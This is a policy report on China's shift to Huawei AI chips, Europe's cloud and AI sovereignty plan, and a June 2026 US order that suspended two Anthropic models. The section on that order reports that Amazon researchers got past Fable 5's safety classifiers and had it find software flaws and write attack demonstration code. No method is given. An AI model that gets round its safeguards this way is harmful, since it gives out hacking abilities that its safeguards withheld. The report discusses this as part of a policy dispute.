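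Even those numbers depend on Huawei getting high-bandwidth memory, almost all of which comes from two South Korean firms and the American company Micron. China's own memory maker, CXMT, planned to start mass-producing an older generation of this memory in 2026, but nobody has yet seen it do so at scale. Chinese chip designers have increasingly bought high-bandwidth memory on the grey market, often at several times the price elsewhere, according to Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* (2026). Huawei says its newest chips use its own memory, but it has not said who makes it or where.

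Huawei has done best in networking. Slower chips can match faster ones if enough of them work as a single machine, so Huawei sells "supernodes" that link hundreds or thousands of processors. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The newer Atlas 960E is designed for up to 4,096. It places the optical parts that carry data closer to the processors, so that about 5,500 of Huawei's own optical units do the work of 48,000 ordinary ones and save more than 550 kilowatts, as Heute's *Huawei zeigt KI-Supercomputer mit 4.096 Prozessoren* (2026) reports. However, Huawei has announced larger machines than it has shown. It said the Atlas 950 would have up to 8,192 chips, but the one it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024.

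### Moving a model from CUDA to CANN

Software is the last thing to rebuild. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers and a description of the calculations to perform with them. The description is much the same on any hardware. Small programs called kernels carry out the calculations, and each performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, as fast as a particular chip allows. Nvidia and its customers have spent years writing and tuning kernels for CUDA, the programming environment for Nvidia's chips. CANN is Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips.

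To move a model, engineers replace each CUDA kernel with one that suits the Ascend chip's memory and number formats. They also replace the code that sends data between chips. Then they check that the model gives the same answers and tune the new kernels until the speed is acceptable. A mismatch in formats can cause a lot of work. For example, the Ascend 910C of 2025 does not support 8-bit floating-point numbers, a compact format that modern training code uses to save time and memory. The Ascend 950 series, which began to appear in 2026, supports them.

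The Chinese developer DeepSeek has made public much of its own move to Huawei's Ascend chips. In September 2026 it released Ascend versions of two libraries that it already used on Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. DeepGEMM handles matrix multiplications, and DeepEP handles communication between chips. The chips have to exchange data constantly because DeepSeek's models contain many specialised parts, called experts, spread over many chips, and only a few experts work on any given piece of text. DeepSeek and Huawei tuned both libraries on a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips.

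Both new libraries keep the commands of the Nvidia versions, so developers can leave the code that calls them almost unchanged, but the code that carries out those commands is new. DeepSeek also added Ascend 950 support to TileLang, a language in which a programmer describes a kernel once and a compiler works out the details for each chip. TileLang still works on Nvidia hardware, and several Chinese chip firms are adopting it. The more kernels people write this way, the less software they have to duplicate for a second chip design.

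Few others can follow DeepSeek yet. Its multiplication library requires the Ascend 950 series, and the published benchmarks ran on a proof-of-concept hardware kit that DeepSeek does not distribute publicly, according to TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* (2026). Huawei sends engineers to large customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them convert training code, and one of its own researchers has reportedly called the chips difficult and unstable to use because of CANN. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, consider the Ascend software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Both views are probably right about different users, since a laboratory that writes its own kernels can get good results from CANN, while a company that expects a ready-to-use library will find many gaps.

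Running a finished model (inference) has also proved easier to move to Chinese chips than training one. DeepSeek used Huawei chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, a smaller model it previewed in April 2026. In June the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines a model after its main training on text and normally takes much less compute. DeepSeek reportedly plans to use Ascend 950 chips as the core hardware for training its next model, V5, in 2027. Until then, the leading Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia for their largest training runs.

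### Chips and electricity for the same compute

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (2026) lists in full the peak speeds Huawei publishes for its chips. Speeds are given in petaflops, and one petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. A chip works faster with 4-bit numbers than with more precise 8-bit ones. The table's last column compares each chip with the H200, which Nvidia could sell to China until November.

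| Huawei chip | Due | 8-bit speed (petaflops) | 4-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory | Chips needed to match 1,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 2,000 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 1,000 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 GB | about 560 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 GB | about 280 |

The H200's speed can be calculated from the November rule. BIS rates chips by multiplying their speed, in trillions of calculations per second, by the number of bits in each number. Its limit of 12 million, divided among 750 H200s, is 16,000 per chip, which equals 2 petaflops with 8-bit numbers.

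The gap with Nvidia's newest chip, the VR200, is far wider. It reaches 35 petaflops when training with 4-bit numbers, 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Inc. Russia. On paper, they would equal 80,000 H200s, or only about 9,100 VR200s. At Huawei's current reference price of just over 250,000 yuan ($37,000) each, the Ascend chips alone would cost about $6 billion.

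These comparisons use peak arithmetic speed, which real workloads never reach. Many tasks are limited by memory instead, and a VR200 has only twice as much memory as a 950DT. DeepSeek's cluster would hold far more data at once than 9,100 VR200s, so it would do much better on some kinds of work than its arithmetic speed suggests.

The best comparison of energy use is between two older machines. According to Goujon and colleagues, Huawei's CloudMatrix, built from Ascend 910C chips, needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 for the same amount of compute. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts with Nvidia's systems would therefore draw 250 with Huawei's. Over a year of constant use, the extra 150 megawatts add up to about 1.3 million megawatt-hours. This costs $105 million at $80 per megawatt-hour, the highest price Goujon and colleagues use in their estimates of available power.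 The same money would buy about 13 CloudMatrix systems at roughly $8 million each, and the data centre would hold several hundred.

Electricity is a small cost compared with the chips, and China has plenty of it. Goujon and colleagues estimate that even if Huawei's systems stay 2.5 times less efficient than Nvidia's, China will have enough power in 2030 for the equivalent of about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia-equipped data centres. They expect the inefficiency to matter more abroad, where countries with strained grids have good reason to choose hardware that needs less power.

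### Who pays in China

China's taxpayers pay part of the cost. The third phase of the state's "Big Fund" for semiconductors has $47.5 billion to invest. Only some of that money counts as duplicated AI spending, because the country also subsidises older kinds of chip for cars and appliances. China's share of the world's production of these older chips rose from about 17% in 2015 to 32% in 2023 and 40% in 2025. The push for self-sufficiency also predates the American controls, so Beijing would probably still be paying for a domestic AI chip without them, though Chinese companies would have less reason to buy it.

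Customers also face higher prices and long waits. In 2026 Huawei raised its reference price for the 950DT by 20 to 50% within two months, before the chip was available, and Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30%. An analyst at Maybank told The Straits Times that SMIC's factories are running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. The analyst expects start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax to suffer most, because they may have to rent compute from their larger rivals.

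Chip shortages also affect the largest companies. Tencent's president said in November that reduced access to advanced compute could lengthen the development of a future version of its Hunyuan model, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Such shortages can delay models and prevent companies from launching services, effects that spending figures do not capture.

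Beijing caused some of the shortage itself. In 8-bit arithmetic, the 600,000 H200s held idle in Hong Kong match the performance of about 1.2 million Ascend 950DTs, Huawei's entire 2027 output in the low case. The government has accepted a large loss of compute now to guarantee customers for Huawei, and it will recover that loss only if the orders help Huawei improve faster.

### The cost to American suppliers

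Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed older chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2% of its total revenue, and it now expects no revenue from such sales. If it still had 95% of a Chinese market worth about $50 billion a year, it would sell roughly $47 billion there annually. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule on remote access could cost Nvidia another $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That loss would be 10 to 14% of Nvidia's current annual revenue rate.

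Nvidia does not expect to lose that money. Its finance chief told investors that the backlog of orders for newer chips would make up for the effect of the rule. While customers elsewhere are queuing for every chip that TSMC can make, Nvidia can replace lost Chinese sales with sales in other countries. It reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. Nvidia would lose the money if the boom ended and it needed the Chinese customers who had by then learned to work with CANN.

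Foreign makers of chipmaking tools have less protection against lost sales in China. The five largest saw their sales there grow very rapidly in 2023 and early 2024, probably in part because Chinese factories were stocking up before controls tightened. Over the next seven quarters, those sales fell by an average of 3% a year, while the five largest Chinese toolmakers grew by 36% a year, according to Goujon and colleagues. By the end of 2025, the Chinese firm Naura had overtaken Tokyo Electron and the American company KLA to become the third-largest supplier of chipmaking tools in China, excluding machines that print circuits. These figures do not separate the effect of controls from that of Chinese subsidies.

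The Cairo Review puts the total cost to American, European and Korean suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars and warns of years of damage to their research budgets. The estimate has no breakdown and dates from mid-2025, before most of the current boom. The warning about research budgets does not currently apply to Nvidia, which made a profit of $65.3 billion in a single quarter. It is more plausible for toolmakers, who lose customers for good when a Chinese factory learns to work with a local machine.

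### What the separation buys

For Washington, the best-supported benefit of the export controls is that they have kept China short of compute. American AI companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Tencent's remarks fit the view of DeepSeek's founder that the gap is mainly in compute. Chinese companies also have less money to spend, so the controls cannot explain the whole gap.

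The effect on what Chinese models can do is much less certain. They have trailed American ones by months rather than years, and nobody knows how far behind they would be with free access to chips. Smuggled chips, rented compute and distillation have all weakened the controls, so the delay so far is probably smaller than it would have been without these workarounds. The November rule is a test of this because it closes the largest legal gap. In Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper, telecoms expert Xiang Ligang concedes that the gap between the top models could last for quite some time (*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, 2026).

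A second argument is that a scarcity of chips made Chinese laboratories more efficient. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits DeepSeek's cheap models to better use of memory and to synthetic training data rather than to the best chips, and concludes that controls alone will largely fail. The timing fits, but there is no comparison group to show that scarcity was the cause. American companies also work hard to cut the cost of running their models, and DeepSeek might have found the same methods with twice as many chips. Efficiency also does not close the gap in compute, because American companies can use the methods DeepSeek publishes on several times as many chips.

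Competition is the weakest of the three benefits so far. Huawei's prices are rising because it cannot make enough chips, and most of the world cannot buy them. Its attempts to export small numbers to the Gulf, Thailand and Malaysia failed under the threat of American retaliation, according to Goujon and colleagues. Competition is stronger inside China, where over 650 outside customers were using Alibaba's own processors through its cloud by August 2026. Buyers elsewhere may have benefited indirectly if American officials fear losing the market. Huang lobbied for the H200 licences by arguing that a ban would help Nvidia's Chinese competitors, and the US government relaxed its rules for a time.

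The main benefit for Beijing is protection against being cut off from foreign suppliers. When Nvidia stopped its shipments in November 2026, Chinese companies already had domestic chips that could run many existing models, and some began to change their plans accordingly. This protection does not yet extend to the largest training runs. Extending it depends on whether DeepSeek can train V5 on Huawei's chips, and on whether SMIC and CXMT can supply enough processors and memory for others to do the same.

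## Europe's plan to build its own cloud and AI computing

Europe, like China, buys most of its AI technology from American companies and wants to depend on them less, but it has chosen a cheaper route than China. It intends to keep buying American chips while taking control of the data centres, the cloud software and the firms that run both. The Belfer Center's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) puts EU spending on proprietary IT, most of it American, at around $300 billion a year. Three non-EU companies hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

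The Act, a law proposed in June 2026, is the centrepiece of the EU's sovereignty package. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for final adoption. Nine days after the Commission presented the package, a US order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* argues that this raised the plan's prominence more than any official announcement could have.

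### Seven gigafactories

An AI gigafactory is a very large data centre for training and running AI models. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC, an EU body that buys supercomputers jointly with member states, invited companies to bid for up to seven, which would cost about €30 billion in total. The table combines funding terms from the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) with minimum sizes from EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026). Sizes are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

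| | Medium sites (up to 4) | Large sites (up to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in phase one | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, phase one | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase two | €400 million | €800 million |

Member states must match the EU's contribution, so public funding will total €10 billion if every site gets the maximum. The Commission hopes private investors will supply the other €20 billion. It originally planned to offer twice as much public support, according to e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*.

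At full size, the seven sites would have the computing power of at least 600,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia shipped ten times as many of its faster Blackwell chips in a single year. The plan would more than double the computing power of the EU's public AI centres, but it is small by the standards of the American companies.

According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running, and the private owners pay for construction by borrowing or investing against that promise. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states have to contribute at least as much. If each pays 17%, €10 billion of public money corresponds to about €29 billion of equipment. That would use up nearly all of the €30 billion, leaving little for buildings, power connections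 and staff, so the public share of the total cost is probably well below a third.

Only the first phase, €1 billion from the EU, is firm. The remaining €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 onwards, which member states have not yet agreed on.

The Commission expected four or five proposals for AI gigafactories and received 77, for 60 locations, commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). EuroHPC has since moved the deadline for medium sites to February 2027, which officials attribute to member states needing time to arrange their funding. It also moved the deadline for large sites from 12 November to 3 December 2026, and El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports a further extension to 30 December.

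Three bidders described growing scepticism about the business model, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, and industry experts said that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The tender expects sites to divide their capacity equally between training models and running them, but the same experts put demand at about 30% training and 70% running. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but remains wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

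To help fill the sites, the tender lets global cloud companies sign up as anchor customers, large tenants whose long contracts reassure lenders. Open Future notes that these tenants can keep control of their own capacity and that the sovereignty conditions may not apply to it. A European gigafactory could therefore open with Microsoft or Amazon as its main user.

### Four levels of sovereignty

Cloud customers in Europe face several distinct risks. Their data may be stored abroad. Engineers abroad may be able to log in to a server in Frankfurt. The server's owner may have to comply with foreign court orders or sanctions. The software's supplier may be able to stop updating it or switch it off remotely.

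The proposed Act responds to these worries with four "assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. The criteria for levels 1 to 3 below are from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), and level 4 follows the summary in Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*. The last column is inferred from the criteria because the Act doesn't include their costs.

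| Level | Main requirements | Likely source of extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company established in the EU, with its equipment and its customers' data there | Small for the big providers, which already have European data centres |
| 2 | Also staff and technical support in the EU, a security certificate, safeguards against foreign access or shutdown, and a plan for replacing foreign software | A second operations team, separate control systems, audits of source code |
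| 3 | Also staff who are EU citizens, and no foreign control of the company unless the Commission makes an exception | A new company or a licensing deal, with fewer customers to share its costs |
| 4 | Also full transparency and control over the supply chain, with no foreign interference | Replacing foreign software |

Costs probably rise most between levels 1 and 2. A global cloud is cheap partly because one team of engineers, one billing system and one set of control software serve customers everywhere. Level 2 breaks up that arrangement by requiring the provider to have people in Europe who can run everything without help from headquarters. The provider must also show that headquarters could not shut the service down even if an American law required it. Level 3 adds costs in another way, by removing the companies with the most customers from the market.

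Each member state would assess what level each of its public services needs, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. The cost depends heavily on those assessments, and little will change if governments put most services at level 1.

Hardware is outside the scope of all four levels. A cloud with the highest rating could run entirely on Nvidia chips.

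### American companies and their European clouds

American providers have started to build for these rules. Amazon has committed €7.8 billion through 2040 to a European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg. The cloud opened in January 2026 with its own staff, billing and control systems. The commitment averages just under €500 million a year over 16 years, less than 1% of the €70.6 billion Amazon's cloud business invested in 2024.

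In France, Microsoft and Google instead license their software to European operators. Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's cloud, and S3NS, controlled by the defence company Thales, runs Google's. This arrangement fits level 3 better than Amazon's does, because level 3 forbids foreign control of the operator but allows foreign software under safeguards. Companies now sell "sovereignty" as a product, a trend that Stanford HAI's *Sovereignty for Sale* examines.

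Whether Amazon's version deserves a level 2 rating depends on whether US law could force the company to hand over its customers' data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel US-headquartered companies to hand over data, and Chatham House identifies it as a growing reason for middle powers to want their own clouds. The law could reach data held by Amazon's subsidiary in Brandenburg because the parent company is in Seattle. Encryption mostly solves the problem for stored files if only the customer holds the key. It is harder to rely on for AI, because a processor normally has to work on decrypted data, although newer chips can shield that data from the operator. Auditors will have to decide how much to trust these protections.

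### What public bodies would pay

The most concrete official figures are the Commission's estimates of what it costs a public body to move to a sovereign cloud, which Agence Europe reported in *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

| Public body | Cost over five years | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small, such as a medium-sized municipality | €4.7–6 million | about €1 million |
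| Medium, such as a national agency | €7.3–8.6 million | about €1.6 million |
| Large, such as a ministry | €16.6–18.6 million | about €3.5 million |

A thousand national agencies would thus pay about €1.6 billion a year in total. This is modest next to $300 billion of annual IT spending, but small bodies bear more of the cost relative to their size, because a ministry pays only three and a half times as much as a municipality and is usually many times larger. The Act's provisions for joint purchasing could reduce this burden.

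These are migration costs, so they don't show whether a sovereign service costs more per month than an ordinary one. The Commission also considers it harder to estimate the cost of migrating systems that are already in a cloud, which is the case most similar to leaving Amazon or Microsoft.

The monthly premium depends mostly on the number of customers. Suppose a separate European operation adds €100 million a year in staff and systems costs. Prices have to rise by 20% to cover this if customers spend €500 million a year on the service, but by only 5% if they spend €2 billion. Procurement rules that steer public bodies towards sovereign clouds would lower the premium for all customers of those clouds, but would leave public bodies that preferred another service worse off.

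### The trillion-euro estimates

Opponents of the European programme usually quote much larger numbers. *Digital Sovereignty*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, is the source of many of them. Its author, Nicklas Lundblad, has worked in technology policy for more than twenty years and most recently led public policy work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company Europe would be trying to replace. CEPA states that the opinions are his own.

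Lundblad estimates that if every American technology company vanished overnight, replacing them over ten years would cost €3.6 trillion, including €500 billion ($582 billion) for cloud and AI. Lundblad calls the method a Fermi approximation, which multiplies round guesses to get the right order of magnitude, and allows for an error of 40% either way.

Some of the individual cost estimates contain errors or lack support. For chips, Lundblad takes a dozen factories at €34 billion each (€408 billion) and adds €200 billion for their suppliers. That makes €608 billion, but the total uses €680 billion. For talent, the text multiplies 500,000 workers by $50,000 a year for ten years and gets $250 billion, which the total counts as €250 billion without converting the currency. The text supports the €500 billion for cloud and AI only by comparison with what American companies spend, and gives no calculation.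 The main text also says this spending aims to match the current abilities of American firms, while the appendix says it aims to win about 20% of the market.

Nearly half of the €3.6 trillion is lost output rather than spending. Lundblad assumes that European companies would have to use inferior tools and that the economy would lose 1% of its output every year, or €1.7 trillion over a decade. He finds that a €300 billion programme of international partnerships would be about ten times cheaper, but he includes no such loss for the partnerships. The ratio of direct costs alone is about six to one.

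ITIF's *Pursuing Digital Sovereignty Could Cost Europe Estimated Trillions Over 10 Years* (2026) repeats the total and calls it conservative. A later article by William Echikson for CEPA gives €3 trillion to €5 trillion without a calculation. Implement Consulting Group's *European Digital Sovereignty*, which makes the case for an open market, argues that restricted access to the best AI tools puts €800 billion of productivity gains at risk. All of these figures come from organisations arguing against restrictions and are best read as claims in that argument.

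Lundblad's estimate is for total self-sufficiency, which the Commission has not proposed, and this is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The €10 billion of public money for gigafactories is 2% of his figure for cloud and AI. His estimate is a fair warning against that goal, which he and the Commission both reject.

### How much of the bill is duplication

Most of Europe's planned spending is on capacity that somebody would have to build anyway. The Act aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, which would cost about €200 billion, mostly in private investment, according to RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*. Separation adds only the extra cost of building and running that capacity in Europe, plus the cost of any that goes unused.

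Electricity accounts for much of the extra cost. It can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the US or China, according to a Commission report cited in KSL's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. If each H100-equivalent needs 0.8 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, the seven gigafactories would draw about 480 megawatts and use 4.2 million megawatt-hours a year. With an American price of $80 per megawatt-hour, Europe would pay $80 to $160 more for each megawatt-hour. Over five years, that would add roughly €1.5 billion to €3 billion, or 5 to 10% of the investment.

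Unused capacity would cost more. If a third of the chips had no customers, €10 billion of the €30 billion would be wasted. The table shows the same calculation for the other figures.

| Spending | Headline | Needed anyway | Added or duplicated by separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigafactories, fully used | €30 billion | Nearly all | €1.5–3 billion in electricity |
| Gigafactories, one-third empty | €30 billion | €20 billion | €10 billion, plus the electricity premium |
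| Tripling data centres | €200 billion | Nearly all | €10–20 billion at the same premium |
| Cloud and AI in CEPA's estimate | €500 billion | About €200 billion | About €300 billion |
| Software and online services in CEPA's estimate | €500 billion | Little | Nearly all |

On these rough assumptions, separation accounts for 5 to 15% of Europe's planned spending, but would account for most of CEPA's direct cost. The weakest number in the table is the share of empty capacity, because it depends on customers who have not signed up yet. The bidders' doubts suggest that some capacity could stay empty. The table leaves out the cost of running separate sovereign clouds because the providers don't publish it.

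A gigafactory's electricity use is also mostly a transfer from some other data centre, so moving the work to Europe could cut or raise emissions, depending on the two power grids. Electricity generation emits roughly 50 grams of carbon dioxide or less per kilowatt-hour in France and Sweden, between 350 and 400 in the US, and around 600 in Poland. All seven sites together would emit about 0.2 million tonnes a year on a French or Swedish grid and 2.5 million on a Polish one, compared with about 1.6 million in the US. Telia and Nokia's consortium, which wants to spread its site across Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia, includes low-carbon power in its pitch.

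Separation also wastes energy and materials when it leaves machines idle. A global cloud can run work for Asian customers on European servers at night, but a cloud that serves only European public bodies cannot. The Act sets a goal of raising average server use towards 50%, which implies that much of the existing capacity is already idle. Its other efficiency goal is a power usage effectiveness of 1.15, which means that cooling and other overheads add no more than 15% to the electricity the computers use. A site that cools by evaporation also uses the local water supply, even if it reduces water use in Virginia.

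### How much independence the money buys

Europe's chip suppliers will still be American. As part of a trade deal with Washington, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips for the gigafactories. The consortium's coordinator must be owned and controlled in the EU, but companies from other OECD countries and Pax Silica signatories can join the bid.

Government-backed AI projects often involve American companies. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index the think tank updated in August 2026, tracks 184 such projects worldwide. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and about half disclose an American one. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that disclose which existing model they started from, 14 use Meta's Llama.

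The share of projects in the index with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026, but this may not mean that projects are becoming more independent. For example, the index lists only Korean partners for A.X K1, a Korean language model, but its developers trained it on more than a thousand Nvidia H200 chips.

As CNAS concludes, a national data centre only moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another, but relying on American chips is less dangerous than relying on American cloud services or closed models. An American company can withdraw a cloud service or a closed model within hours. If it stops selling chips, those already installed keep working. They age and go without spare parts and software updates, but their owner has perhaps a few years to find a replacement, and that time is much of what Europe is buying.

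The value of the time depends on how likely a cut-off is and how much of the damage the gigafactories could prevent. If losing American AI cost the EU 1% of a year's output, or €170 billion, and the sites could keep enough essential services running to prevent a tenth of the loss, they would save €17 billion. If separation adds €3 billion to the cost of the sites, they are worth having as insurance when the chance of a cut-off during their lifetime is above 18%. With a third of the capacity empty and an added cost of €13 billion, the threshold is 76%. Empty chips would be available in an emergency, but operators would have to remove existing customers from full ones. Capacity rented to American anchor customers might be the hardest to reclaim.

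The sites would also need a model to run. Mistral, the French developer, offers one, and anyone can download the best Chinese and American open-weight models in advance. A European fallback therefore doesn't require Europe to develop its own frontier model, which would be far more expensive.

### The Galileo precedent

Europe has duplicated an American system before, and few people now regret it. The US military runs GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. EU governments approved their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 2002. Critics asked why taxpayers should pay for a signal that the US provided for free. Galileo began service in December 2016, by which time it had cost about €10 billion, or little more than €20 per EU resident.

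GPS and Galileo turned out to be more useful together than apart. Most new phones receive both, which improves accuracy between tall buildings and lets either system cover for the other. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, phones kept working with GPS and most users noticed nothing. If Europe had replaced GPS with a closed system of its own, those users would have had no satellite navigation during the failure.

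AI computing is harder to duplicate well than a satellite navigation system like Galileo. A navigation signal costs the same however many people use it, and a satellite works for a decade or more. Chips serve a limited number of users and fall behind within a few years, so a gigafactory must keep buying new ones. Even Galileo did not make Europe fully independent. In 2024, with its own Ariane 6 rocket running late, the EU launched Galileo satellites on American SpaceX rockets.

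Under the original plan for Galileo, private companies would pay two-thirds of the cost of deploying the satellites in return for future revenue. Because GPS was free, Galileo might not attract customers, and the companies could not agree on who would carry that risk. The partnership collapsed in 2007, and EU taxpayers paid for the whole deployment. The gigafactories have the same split between public and private money and the same doubt about whether customers will come. If investors hold back again, the Commission will have to find the other €20 billion or build fewer sites.

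## The June 2026 US order that cut off two AI models

Europe is planning data centres partly to protect itself against losing access to American AI, and in June 2026 it briefly lost access to two American models. The US Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using the two newest models from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public got access back after 18 days.

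The US had never before used export controls to cut off a running AI service. One of the two models was the best available tool for finding software flaws, and the people using it to protect networks lost access to it along with everyone else.

### Eighteen days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, which offers chosen partners early access to its strongest models for defensive work. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are members.

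Anthropic released Fable 5 generally with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything resembling hacking. It set them to also block many harmless requests, so that anyone who got past them would usually reach only harmless material. CEPA notes that American and British officials reviewed the model before its release.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign national in any country, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide that evening. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

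Anthropic's engineers then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but did not extend to Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

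Foreign members of Project Glasswing may have waited longer than the widely quoted 18 days to regain access to Mythos 5. That figure is for Fable 5, which is much less useful for security work. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and was still working with the government on access for international partners.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

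Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted the letter. Amazon's researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code demonstrating an attack.

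*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest public defence of the order, given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the bypass made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that the government resorted to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Tech Policy Press mentions another possible motive, a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities.

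Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that the letter contained no details of the threat and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. In its view, the bypass was narrow and exposed minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so recalling models over a bypass of this size would stop all new releases. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

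Two weeks of testing supported the narrower part of this reply. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration attack. According to the R Street Institute, a security researcher who reviewed the findings said Amazon's team had been asking what "normal defenders would ask AI".

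The government's broader worry is harder to dismiss. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos behind its safeguards and the weaker models do not, so even a harmless breach suggests that a serious one may be possible. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. But nobody had found one by June, despite thousands of hours of attempts. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, later examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, by Anthropic's account. On the published facts, the government had a reason to demand a repair but little reason to demand it overnight.

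In February, President Trump had already told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its Pentagon contracts. Some critics therefore saw the June order as punishment. Others replied that Anthropic had advertised Mythos as dangerous and had little reason to object when officials believed it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

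In return for the disruption, the government got a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary programming. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access and faster warnings about new bypasses, and began working with other companies to draft a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is.

### From controlling chips to controlling access

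Export law is simplest to apply to objects that cross a border, such as chips. It also covers "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Giving such information to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have extended export controls to the weights, or parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Weights can be copied and sent abroad like any other file, so the concept of an export still applies to them.

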